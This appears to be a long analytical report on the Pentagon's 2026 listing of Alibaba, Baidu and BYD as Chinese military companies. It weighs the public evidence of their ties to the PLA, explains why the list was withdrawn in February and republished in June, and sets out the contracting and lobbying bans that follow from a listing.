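The Pentagon made the same two findings about Baidu as about Alibaba, and Baidu has not specifically answered either. Baidu gave its fullest statement to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which printed it in *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026). Baidu "categorically" rejected its inclusion and said there was "no credible justification" for it. Like the denial in Baidu's own release, this statement rejects the Pentagon's legal conclusion but does not address the facts that would support it, such as whether Baidu has worked with MIIT on research or has a joint venture with a state-owned enterprise.

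BYD's stock-exchange announcement also does not mention the enterprise zone. This should be the easiest of the three ties to dispute, because BYD knows where its factories and offices are and could challenge the Pentagon to name the zone. BYD's denial does cover the whole group, including its subsidiaries, which is useful because an indirect tie may run through a subsidiary.

The announcement left open whether BYD would challenge the listing, but the company told Reuters it would use all "feasible administrative and legal means" to protect its interests, according to GB News' *BYD accused of 'aiding Chinese military'*.

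It would be unfair to infer much from the two companies' silence on the details. Stock-exchange announcements are short, and lawyers usually advise against arguing facts in public before a possible lawsuit. The companies would also find it hard to rebut an affiliation that the Pentagon has not described, because if they guessed at the basis, they might deny the wrong thing or disclose a connection the Pentagon had not found.

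## What public evidence is there that the three companies help China's military?

The public evidence that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD help the PLA is mostly indirect. The most serious allegation is against Alibaba, and it rests on American intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Baidu set up a laboratory with a military electronics institute in 2018, and PLA researchers later tried out Baidu's public chatbot. BYD announced a partnership with a missile maker in 2018, but the Pentagon published no direct evidence against the company, as Electrek (2026) noted. American officials argue that private Chinese companies are often hard to distinguish from state-owned ones.

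### What the PLA buys from private companies

A contract would be the clearest proof of help, and the PLA publishes some of its contracts. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, extracted the winners, bidders and prices with language models, and checked a subset by hand. They found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named the parent on its website.

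Of those 338 organisations, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. Many private companies therefore supply the Chinese military with AI, but the biggest suppliers are still mostly the traditional ones. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. CETC, the state military-electronics group, won 90 contracts, while the leading private winner, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20. The average contract was worth about $170,000 for a private company and $747,000 for a state-owned one.

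The private contract winners highlighted in the paper include iFlytek Digital, the satellite-data company PIESAT and the drone maker Chengdu JOUAV, but not Alibaba, Baidu or BYD. Those three would be unusually large for this group, and unusually old, since two thirds of the private suppliers were founded after 2010. They would also have little to gain financially. The contracts with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, less than a tenth of Alibaba's quarterly cloud revenue.

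None of this proves that the companies don't help China's military. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts and think their data almost certainly understate what the Chinese defence sector buys. They lack some notices from early 2023, and they did not profile the many organisations that won only one contract. They also relied on companies to report their own ownership, so a subsidiary that hid its parent would count as a separate firm. Because they looked only for AI contracts, their results have little bearing on whether BYD sells trucks or batteries to the PLA.

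### Weaker kinds of evidence

Without a contract to cite, researchers and politicians rely on other signs. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected many of them in its December 2025 letter, which urged the Pentagon to list more companies. It noted, for instance, that Chinese troops had exercised with a rifle-carrying robot dog made by Unitree, and that a PLA armoured vehicle had carried a laser sensor made by LeiShen in a 2025 parade. For Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, it cited only a press report that the Pentagon already wanted to list them. The committee did not need to argue for companies the Pentagon had already picked, so the lack of detail is a poor guide to what evidence it had about them.

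The table ranks the main kinds of evidence roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it shows about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the PLA | iFlytek Digital's 20 AI contracts | It chose to supply the military |
| Its product in military hands | Unitree's robot dog | The PLA has the product, perhaps through a dealer |
| Partnership with an arms maker | BYD's 2018 agreement with a missile maker | It was willing to cooperate, but may have delivered nothing |
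| Joint research paper | A Xiaomi researcher's 2021 study with the PLA General Hospital, on predicting which patients need dialysis | It has had contact with the PLA, perhaps on a civilian subject |
| State shareholder | The 5.32% of WuXi AppTec held through an AVIC fund | The state may have influence, depending on the stake |
| Military use of a public or open model | A PLA laboratory's plan to run Alibaba's Qwen | Very little |
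| Ordinary regulation | MIIT's rules for internet companies | Nothing |

The ranking concerns help to the military, not the legal definition, which weaker evidence can satisfy.

### The White House memo on Alibaba

On 15 November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against American targets. According to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025), the White House claimed in the memo that Alibaba gives customer data to the Chinese authorities and the PLA, including IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records. Barchart, a financial news site, reported further allegations that Alibaba had provided AI services to the PLA and that its employees had passed on knowledge of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

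The memo deserves some weight because it draws on declassified top-secret intelligence, as The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports* explains. But the Financial Times could not verify the claims and did not specify which capabilities or operations were involved. According to Bloomberg, the memo also did not detail what the Chinese military was supposedly targeting. The nature of the data is unclear too, since Trivium China (2025), a research firm, describes it as American users' data, whereas AFP mentions only "customer data".

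Alibaba told AFP that the report was "completely false", questioned the motives behind the anonymous leak and called it a malicious attempt to undermine Trump's trade deal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). A political motive would not by itself make the leaked intelligence inaccurate, though Alibaba's suspicion is understandable because the memo was dated 1 November, shortly after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea.

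Some later accounts treat the memo's claims as more settled than they are. FDD wrote in June 2026 that the White House had accused Alibaba of cooperating with the Chinese military to find weaknesses in American networks. FDD did not mention the denial or the failure to verify the claims. The Pentagon did not repeat the allegation in its notice that month. The conduct alleged in the memo would be more serious than selling software to the PLA, but nobody outside the government can currently tell whether it happened.

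### Alibaba's satellite venture and its AI models

Alibaba's best-documented link to the defence industry is Qianxun Spatial Intelligence, a positioning company it founded with the arms maker Norinco. Qianxun built a national network of ground stations that makes BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS, more precise. Kharon reports that Chinese military sources have publicly said the PLA uses BeiDou in combat training, airborne operations, navigation and field exercises. This doesn't show that the PLA uses Qianxun's stations, and BeiDou also has a very large number of civilian users.

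There is also evidence that the PLA is interested in Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company. Only one referred to Qwen. Alibaba did not reply to Reuters' questions about military use.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 paper by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on CSET researchers' review of thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the previous three years. It reports that the PLA asked suppliers to deploy models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, iFlytek and others. In one request, from May 2025, a PLA laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with the language models Qwen-32B and one from DeepSeek.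 This may be the same document that Reuters found, so the two reports may not be separate evidence.

These requests are also weaker evidence than the contract notices, because they record what a military unit wanted to buy, not what it received or from whom. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024, therefore treats them as a guide to the PLA's priorities and ambitions.

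Evidence that the PLA uses Alibaba's cloud, meaning its rented computers, is harder to find. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA "very likely" uses models from Alibaba Cloud. But Alibaba Cloud is the division that develops Qwen, so this claim is about models, not rented computers. PLA units sometimes look for cloud computing. In July 2024 one asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). McFaul and Bresnick do not name a supplier. A record that Alibaba had filled such an order would be much better evidence than any mention of Qwen.

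### Why military use of an open model proves little

The weights of many Qwen versions are public, so anyone can download a model, copy it to a computer with no internet connection and adapt it with their own data. Alibaba receives no payment, does not learn who the user is and cannot switch the copy off. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The PLA laboratory's request for chips to run Qwen fits this pattern, because a user who has the chips and the weights needs nothing more from Alibaba.

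Chinese military researchers also use American companies' AI models. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, describes a PLA intelligence and cyber warfare unit that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. The unit then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used Anthropic's Claude, which is not offered commercially in China, to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Military use of a company's models therefore does not prove that the company is helping the PLA.

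Open models still benefit the PLA, whatever their makers intend. McFaul and Bresnick list adopting these models as one of two ways the PLA gains from China's civilian technology sector, along with contracts with private suppliers. The benefit from open models is a reasonable argument for worrying about Qwen, and for their proposal to limit China's access to advanced chips. But that argument is about the effects of publishing a model, and would apply equally to Meta. According to Recorded Future, the PLA very likely uses Meta's models as well.

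The evidence would be much stronger if a company had installed, adapted or maintained a model for a military customer. A senior State Department official made roughly that accusation against DeepSeek, saying it had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official cited DeepSeek's appearance in more than 150 procurement records and its technology services to PLA research institutes. The services are the more serious allegation, because the records could largely reflect contractors and military units using a free model.

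### Baidu and the Ernie paper

In January 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the PLA's Information Engineering University had tested an experimental military AI system using Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. Their paper had appeared in the Chinese journal Command Control & Simulation in December 2023. Newsday reported that the researchers prompted Ernie Bot to produce simulated response plans for Libyan troops facing an American attack. They also used iFlytek's chatbot, Spark.

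Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by more than 11.5% on the next trading day. The company told Global Times that it had not done business with the authors or their institutions or given them any "tailored service", and that Ernie Bot was open to the public. Richard Windsor, who runs the technology blog Radio Free Mobile, called the link to the PLA "tenuous at best", according to Mobile World Live. He argued that the owners of public language models cannot control who uses them.

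That goes slightly too far, because Ernie Bot, unlike a downloaded model, ran on Baidu's own computers. Baidu could in principle have seen the prompts or blocked an account. But it would have had to notice a few military questions among those from a huge number of users, and the researchers apparently used only the functions open to everyone. The paper therefore shows very little about Baidu, though it does show what interested the PLA in 2023.

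Baidu also told China Daily that it had no collaboration with any military institution (Meng, 2024, *Baidu strongly refutes rumor surrounding Ernie bot in recent reports*). This broader denial is harder to reconcile with a laboratory that Baidu set up in January 2018 with the 28th Research Institute of CETC. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, wrote at the time that the laboratory was meant to apply AI, big data and cloud computing to military command systems. The institute, also called the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, describes itself as China's first institute for automating command. McFaul and colleagues' data include five contracts that it won.

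Baidu's statement may still be literally true. CETC is a state-owned company, not part of the armed forces, and the laboratory may have closed by 2024. The announcement does not show that the laboratory built anything. But the laboratory is better evidence than the Ernie paper, because Baidu chose CETC as its partner. SASAC supervises CETC, so the laboratory could be the indirect tie to SASAC that the Pentagon had in mind, though the Pentagon has not said so.

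More recent evidence about Baidu is thin. Even the hawkish FDD named no military project or customer of the company's in its June 2026 account of the list. It repeated the Pentagon's findings about MIIT and SASAC and called Baidu one of Beijing's "national AI champions", which is a statement about industrial policy. McFaul and Bresnick did not name Baidu among the companies whose models the PLA had requested, although they added "and others" to their list.

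### BYD's partners and industrial zones

Most of the detailed public claims about BYD come from one seven-year-old report, *Building the China Dream*, which an American manufacturing lobby group hosts online. De La Bruyère and Picarsic (2019) wrote it for Radarlock, a research company they ran, using Chinese press reports, company filings and their own database. They aimed to show that BYD serves a state strategy, so their facts are more useful than their conclusions.

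Their strongest evidence is an agreement BYD announced in April 2018 for "strategic cooperation" with the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, the country's largest developer and producer of missiles and space rockets. The two planned to work together in fields including materials, guidance, sensors, testing and autonomy. Press releases described the agreement as a "new step" in military-civil fusion for both sides. Gasgoo's *BYD Responds to Inclusion in US Department of Defense "Chinese Military Companies"* (2026) reported that BYD told the Hong Kong stock exchange in June 2026 that it is not a military-civil fusion enterprise. That statement appears inconsistent with the 2018 press releases.

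It is unclear how much came of the agreement. The report names no product, payment or project that followed, and many "strategic cooperation" agreements signed by Chinese companies amount to statements of intent. The academy belongs to a state-owned aerospace group under SASAC, so if BYD and the academy still work together, the agreement could help explain the Pentagon's finding that BYD is affiliated with SASAC.

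de La Bruyère and Picarsic also shed light on the unnamed "military-civil fusion enterprise zone" in the Pentagon's notice. They place BYD research centres in three such zones, in Beijing, Xi'an and Baotou. On its website, the Xi'an zone said it was guided by military demand and helped civilian technology to expand into the military field. BYD's own annual report for 2018 records 600 million yuan in subsidies from that zone. State help received through a fusion zone is enough to make a company a contributor under the statute, so if the Xi'an zone qualifies as one, BYD may find this ground hard to dispute.

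But the 600 million yuan is poor evidence of military work. The report describes it as "subsidies on marketing incentives", and the zone's website listed BYD among the pillars of its automotive industry. Stefanie Kam, a policy analyst at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the BBC that companies had probably been flagged because they took part in state programmes, not because there was clear evidence of military ties, according to Carscoops' *BYD Builds Buses In California. The Pentagon Just Called It A Chinese*. Her explanation fits what is known about BYD and the zones.

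BYD also belonged to an alliance that pools electric vehicle data under MIIT's "supervision" and "guidance". This could support the Pentagon's MIIT finding, but the report's source for the ministry's role is Baidu's online encyclopedia. The alliance's founding members included most of China's big state carmakers, and its stated purpose was to provide data services to government, business and the public.

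Two other claims are weaker. In 2019 BYD shared a national science prize for lithium batteries with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has ties to SASTIND, and with a small battery company that supplied an AVIC battery project. This is the basis for the paper's conclusion that BYD's expertise "fuels" a state military enterprise. But the other participants in the AVIC project, listed in the paper's own footnote, are mostly makers of cars, buses and battery parts, so it looks like an electric-vehicle project that belonged to an aircraft maker.

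The other claim concerns Wang Zidong, who in 2019 was both an independent director of BYD and the head of a battery laboratory at a research institute of Norinco, an arms maker. He had also helped write national military standards. He was a personal link between the two companies, but independent directors do not run a company, and his holding both jobs does not show that technology passed between his employers.

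There is little public evidence that BYD builds vehicles or batteries for the PLA. De La Bruyère and Picarsic looked for such connections but identified no military vehicle or PLA contract.

### Can Chinese law force them to help?

Some American politicians think it doesn't matter whether contracts can be found, because a Chinese company could not refuse an order from Beijing. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China said in *Moolenaar* (2025), a statement issued after the report on the White House memo, that Alibaba "has no choice but to give up sensitive data on its customers" and would otherwise suffer as Jack Ma did. Ma, Alibaba's founder, largely disappeared from public view after he criticised Chinese financial regulators in 2020.

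The legal part of this argument is sound. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Rules in force since September 2021 also require companies to report security flaws in their network products to MIIT within two days. Companies that received a secret order could hardly announce it, so their denials are weaker evidence than they would be in a country where companies could challenge such orders openly in court.

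The intelligence law lets Beijing compel companies to help, but that is not evidence that it has done so. The law applies to every company in China, including thousands that the Pentagon has not listed, so it cannot show that Alibaba, Baidu or BYD in particular has helped the PLA. It is a good reason not to store sensitive American data with any Chinese company, but not to single out these three. The statute behind the list also bases listing on a company's actual ties, not on what Beijing might demand of it.

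In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that programs all over the world use to keep records of their activity. The company told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

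Moolenaar could fairly cite this as proof that Beijing expects to hear about such flaws and punishes companies that are slow to report them. Alibaba could reply that its engineers did what engineers at any responsible company would do, and that it was punished for it. The episode is less helpful to Alibaba's argument that MIIT is only its regulator, because a company does not normally have a partnership with its regulator that the regulator can suspend.

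## Why was the list published in February, withdrawn, and published again in June?

The Pentagon had chosen Alibaba, Baidu and BYD for the list by 7 October 2025, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg told Congress that they and five other companies belonged on it. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version that included the three, then took it down within about an hour. It published the final version on 8 June, after President Trump visited Beijing.

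White House officials reportedly objected to the February list because the Pentagon had dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers from it, so the withdrawal probably had little to do with Alibaba, Baidu or BYD. The most likely reason the corrected version took almost four months is the Beijing summit.

### Feinberg's eight companies

Feinberg wrote to the heads of the House and Senate armed services committees. He named Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, WuXi AppTec, RoboSense, Zhongji Innolight, Eoptolink and Hua Hong Semiconductor, according to *Pentagon cited Alibaba on Chinese military aid in Oct 7 letter*, Capaccio's November 2025 Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. RoboSense makes sensors for self-driving cars and robots, Innolight and Eoptolink make optical parts that connect AI chips, and Hua Hong makes chips.

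The June list includes six of the eight companies but not Eoptolink or Hua Hong, and the Pentagon has not explained why. Eoptolink's absence is odd because Innolight is in the same business, and Nvidia has identified both as partners. In June the Pentagon found that SASAC indirectly owns Innolight, so perhaps it could not find a similar shareholding in Eoptolink. Perhaps one or both companies persuaded officials not to list them. But Feinberg wrote that the department "has determined" that all eight were Chinese military companies, and the law requires the Pentagon to list every company that qualifies, so either the Pentagon changed its mind about two of them or Feinberg wrote before it had made a final decision.

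The date of Feinberg's letter rules out two explanations for the three listings. He wrote it three weeks before Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October, so the Pentagon was not reacting to the truce. The White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the PLA was dated 1 November, so it did not prompt the decision either, though the intelligence behind it might have.

WuXi's experience suggests that the Pentagon had largely stopped listening to companies by then. On 25 August 2025, WuXi asked for a meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The two sides agreed to meet in October, then postponed until November because government funding had lapsed. Before they met, Feinberg, the department's deputy head, sent Congress his letter with the department's conclusion. WuXi did not know about the letter when it argued its case at the November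 meeting.

### Pressure from Congress

After Bloomberg revealed the letter, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to act on it. On 18 December 2025 Sen. Rick Scott (2025) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to add Alibaba and the seven others immediately. The same day, Scott and eight other committee and subcommittee chairs signed the longer letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which requested many more names.

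When the June list came out, the House Select Committee on China pointed out that it included some of the companies the committee had asked for: RoboSense, WuXi AppTec, the robot maker Unitree, and the screen makers BOE and Tianma. Feinberg had already picked RoboSense and WuXi AppTec, so the committee's letter can explain at most the other three listings, and the Pentagon may have been considering those companies anyway.

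Lawmakers also failed to get several prominent companies listed. The Wire China (2026) names the AI developer DeepSeek, the battery maker Gotion and the surveillance company Tiandy. The June notice also omits Xiaomi, the phone maker, and LeiShen, whose sensor appeared on a PLA vehicle. Congress could evidently press the Pentagon but not decide which companies it listed. The December letters did not produce the decision on Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which was two months old by then.

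### The list of 13 February

On Friday 13 February 2026 the Federal Register put the new list on "public inspection", where it displays documents before formally publishing them. The list stayed up for about an hour, according to Martina and Alper of Reuters, though other reports give half an hour or a few minutes. The Pentagon then sent the Federal Register a letter asking it to "withdraw the notice from publication", without giving a reason. The website replaced the document with a message that an agency had requested its withdrawal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026). The January 2025 list therefore stayed in force.

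Caixin's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reports that the notice reappeared online the next day and disappeared again that evening. The court's chronology mentions only one withdrawal. The second appearance fell on a Saturday, when the Federal Register does not normally publish, so a website error seems more likely than a second reversal by the Pentagon.

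The February version left out two memory-chip makers already on the Pentagon's list, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). The Pentagon had added YMTC in January 2024 and CXMT a year later. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and the Taipei Times (2024) described it as China's leading memory-chip maker when the Pentagon listed it.

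The Pentagon has never said why it wanted to drop YMTC and CXMT. In December 2025, YMTC sued over its listing, according to Caixin, and government lawyers may have thought the case would be hard to defend. That would not explain the decision to drop CXMT, which did not sue until August 2026.

### What reportedly went wrong

Bloomberg reported the fullest explanation, which O'Keeffe summarised in June. It relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither the Pentagon nor the White House has publicly confirmed it.

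In this account, Trump's national security officials had raised concerns about removing the chipmakers CXMT and YMTC before the list came out. They worried that removal would wrongly suggest that the United States no longer saw the two companies as a threat, just before a Trump–Xi meeting then planned for late March. They also worried that it could strengthen the companies against the American memory maker Micron and its South Korean rivals Samsung and SK Hynix. When the list appeared without the chipmakers, a senior White House official called the Pentagon to complain that it had ignored these concerns, and defence officials rushed to get the list taken down.

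There is reasonable circumstantial support for this. On the day of the withdrawal, before Bloomberg published its account, Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that it looked like a problem with "interagency sign-off on some of the companies being removed". He predicted that the additions would probably stand and that some of the removals might not. In June the Pentagon kept the additions and restored CXMT and YMTC, largely as he had predicted. However, Sayers may have been talking to the same officials as Bloomberg.

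If the account is right, the White House withdrew the list because its officials thought it was too lenient on two companies, not to avoid offending Beijing. They are not reported to have objected to including Alibaba, Baidu or BYD.

People outside government made similar arguments about the chipmakers. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, reports that Micron officials warned members of Congress that China could turn CXMT and YMTC into global giants, as it had its solar and battery makers. He adds that, by some measures, the two undercut competitors' prices by 15%. This is a serious argument about industrial policy, and dependence on Chinese memory chips could become a security problem, but it has little to do with whether either company is affiliated with the PLA, MIIT or SASAC.

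Those are the questions the Pentagon must answer under the statute. In its June Federal Register notice, the Pentagon found that CXMT is directly affiliated with MIIT and indirectly with SASAC. It also found that SASAC indirectly owns YMTC and that YMTC has ties to MIIT and SASTIND. Such ties do not usually form in four months, so it is hard to see why the Pentagon left the companies off the February list if the ties were sufficient for listing in June.

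The reversal could also cause the Pentagon trouble in court. In the WuXi ruling, the judge repeated the rule that an agency acts arbitrarily if it "relied on factors which Congress has not intended it to consider". Micron's market share and the signal sent before a summit are not part of the definition of a Chinese military company. Still, the Pentagon could reply that the White House only made it look again and that it then found both companies qualified, which may well be true because the definition is so loose.

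### Four months of waiting

Officials did not expect a long delay. On 13 February, *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, BYD To Chinese Military List, Then Reportedly Pulls Filing* (Haider, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that defence officials planned to release the list the following week. Restoring two names and writing two sentences about them should not have taken much longer than that.

The obvious reason to wait was Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, which slipped from earlier in the spring to mid-May. *Trump-Xi summit projects stability, but US-China challenges remain* (Dress, 2026) reports that the visit produced Chinese promises to buy American goods and an agreement to formalise boards on trade and investment, while Trump made no significant concessions. The Pentagon released the list less than a month after the visit. FDD connects the withdrawal to the visit but gives no source.

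The administration was holding back other measures against China at the time. Martina and Alper reported in February that it had shelved several, including a ban on China Telecom's operations in the United States. In June, ten days after the Pentagon's announcement, Reuters (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the government had delayed adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology. An interagency committee had approved those additions the year before, and the delay was reportedly meant to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. CXMT remained on the Pentagon's list, which is the less harsh of the two. Holding up the Section 1260H list because of the summit would fit this pattern, but none of this evidence proves that it happened.

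O'Keeffe notes that the delay also gave companies time to lobby and prepare lawsuits. On 8 June, WuXi wrote to Feinberg, disputing all three findings against it and offering to answer questions. The Pentagon posted the list a few hours later. The notice is dated 5 June, so officials had apparently finished the text before WuXi's letter arrived. The sentence about WuXi was the same as in February.

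DLA Piper (2026) found the February and June versions almost identical and called the treatment of the two chipmakers the "sole notable difference". Any lobbying by Alibaba, Baidu or BYD in the four months between the versions did not get them off the list.

The Washington Times (2026) counted 154 companies and subsidiaries on the February list, and the Pentagon counted 188 in June, a larger difference than that description suggests. CXMT and YMTC account for two of the 34 extra names. Most of the rest are probably subsidiaries, since subsidiaries made up 48 of June's 65 additions. The Pentagon probably either added them in the spring or counted them differently.

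### The ten removals

The Pentagon went ahead with ten other removals in June. Morrison Foerster, like WilmerHale, puts them down to a lack of American operations.

One of the ten is China Traffic Construction USA, Inc. It may have closed or stopped trading, but the notice does not say so.

The removals changed little for the corporate groups involved. The parent of China National Chemical Engineering, for example, remains on the list, as do CNOOC and COSCO. Removing CXMT and YMTC would have mattered far more, because each is a major company in its own right.

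### Two companies called TP-Link

The Pentagon listed TP-Link Technologies, a Chinese company that sells routers mainly to customers in China. Americans are more likely to know TP-Link Systems, a separate company based in California. US officials have scrutinized that company on security grounds because of its large share of the American router market. O'Keeffe said the choice was still confusing, since the list is supposed to cover companies that operate in the United States.

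Bloomberg Government's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) shows that the Pentagon had already named the Chinese company TP-Link Technologies in February. It had four months to correct any mistake, so naming the company again in June was not a last-minute slip. In the June notice, the Pentagon found TP-Link Technologies directly affiliated with the PLA, a stronger claim than it made about Alibaba, Baidu or BYD. Perhaps it had evidence of that tie only for TP-Link Technologies.

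Few Americans buy from the TP-Link company that the Pentagon listed. The listing does not apply to TP-Link Systems, which the Pentagon did not name. A spokeswoman for TP-Link Systems told Bloomberg that the company was not subject to the listing or its restrictions.

### Security judgement or politics?

Washington's China specialists disagree about what the episode shows. Craig Singleton of FDD called the June list "a post-summit reality check", since the competition was continuing even though Trump and Xi had met. On this reading, the Pentagon made a security judgement in 2025 and diplomacy only delayed its publication. Bloomberg, in a phrase quoted by Semafor, described the administration as "at odds with itself" over China, which suggests that the list's contents depend on who objects and when.

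For Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the record mostly supports Singleton. The Pentagon chose them before the truce, the December letters from Congress and the quarrel over memory chips, and it kept to that choice through the list's withdrawal, a summit and months of possible lobbying. Politics seems to have affected the timing, but there is no good evidence that it determined whether the companies were listed.

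If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Pentagon put the chipmakers CXMT and YMTC back on the list because of a White House complaint that was partly about competition with Micron, although the list is supposed to be based on a legal definition. The disappearance of Eoptolink and Hua Hong is also hard to explain as the result of a purely technical process, though there may be an innocent explanation that the Pentagon has not given.

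The Pentagon may have chosen the companies carelessly, even if its decision was firm. It said in its June press release that it had identified them after "due diligence". Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that "Not a lot of effort was put into developing this list." He was judging from the published justifications, but the WuXi case gives his criticism some support. The internal report on WuXi is dated 29 May 2026, nearly eight months after Feinberg told Congress that the company qualified, and a judge later found fault with every reason it gave. The report may have updated an earlier analysis. If it didn't, officials wrote down their reasons long after making the decision.

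## What does a listing restrict, and what has it cost the companies?

A Section 1260H listing mainly restricts what the US government may buy, and most of the restrictions apply to the Pentagon. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all say that limits on military purchasing do not affect their business. American shoppers and companies can still deal with them, and investors can still trade their shares. The best-documented losses from the June list are those of WuXi AppTec, a drug contractor whose American customers often depend on federal money.

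### The bans on Pentagon contracts

The entity ban has applied since 30 June 2026. Under Section 805 of the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract for goods, services or technology with a listed company or any company it controls. Cleary Gottlieb notes that "control" has the same meaning as in the rules on foreign investment, where it depends on who can decide a company's important matters and not only on who owns most of its shares. The ban therefore also covers Alibaba's cloud business, which has no entry of its own on the list.

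Contracts that a listed company signed before the ban began are exempt, according to Arnold & Porter (2023). The ban also covers renewals, so these contracts can presumably run only until their term ends. Another exception covers services that connect to a third party's network, such as phone roaming. The Pentagon probably needs this exception because China's three big phone companies are all on the list.

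The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) added the ban to the Pentagon's contracting rules on 29 June. The change stays in force until the department withdraws it or writes it into the permanent rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers subcontractors. Kobes and colleagues write that it does, and Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) describes it as barring defence contractors from working directly with listed companies. Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026) treats it as covering only the Pentagon's own contracts. This narrower reading fits the law better, because Congress restricted whom the Pentagon may contract with, and a subcontract is an agreement between two private firms.

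The entity ban probably does little on its own, because few of the newly listed companies sell directly to the American military. Cleary Gottlieb expected the immediate effect to be limited.

The product ban, due to take effect on 30 June 2027, covers indirect purchases. It will bar the Pentagon from buying goods or services that "include goods or services produced or developed by" a listed company or a company under its control.

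However, Congress made a broad exemption for components. Arnold & Porter explain that procurement law defines a component as any "item" that reaches the government inside a finished product or another component. The Pentagon could therefore still buy a radio containing a listed company's chip. WilmerHale reads the exemption as also covering parts within components.

Others describe a much stricter ban. Greenberg Traurig warns that it will apply to a listed company's goods anywhere in the supply chain. The Pentagon's guidance page for suppliers, *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*, describes a ban on goods and services "incorporating" those of listed companies and does not mention the exemption for parts. Kobes and colleagues think future regulations will decide how far down the supply chain the ban reaches. But regulations cannot remove an exemption that Congress wrote into the statute. If parts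 are exempt, the ban mostly covers services and finished goods that a contractor buys and passes on.

Contractors may still be more cautious than the statute requires. Kobes and colleagues warn that a company supplying banned goods risks liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who defraud the government. Some contractors may find it cheaper to drop a Chinese supplier than to work out whether its parts are exempt.

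A contractor that needs more time can ask for a waiver. It must explain why the product is critical to a military mission and why the market offers no mature alternative, and submit a detailed plan for phasing out the supplier. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defence whose office manages the list, urged contractors to start early. He said asking for waivers in 2027 would be "a painful process for everyone", Federal News Network reported.

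### The lobbying ban

Congress also made it harder for listed companies to hire lobbyists, through the defence act for 2025. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not contract with a company if that company, its parent or one of its subsidiaries has a contract with a lobbyist who also works for a listed company. Lobbyists therefore have a reason to avoid listed companies, because their other clients could become ineligible for Pentagon contracts, though the rule does not penalise the listed companies themselves.

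An aircraft maker could lose its eligibility for Pentagon contracts if it gets tax advice from a Washington firm that also lobbies for Baidu. The ban applies whatever the contractor hired the lobbyist to do (Skadden, 2026). It applies even if the firm's lobbying for Baidu is too slight to require registration under the lobbying laws.

The aircraft maker would be safe if it had made "reasonable inquiries" into the firm's lobbying and concluded that the ban did not apply. But Covington's *Regulations Issued for New Restrictions on Defense Contractors Retaining Outside Consultants* (2026) found no guidance on this defence in the Pentagon's new rule. Parker Poe (2026) noticed that the rule defines Chinese military companies more broadly than the statute does, so a contractor might have to ask about lobbying for companies that are not on the list.

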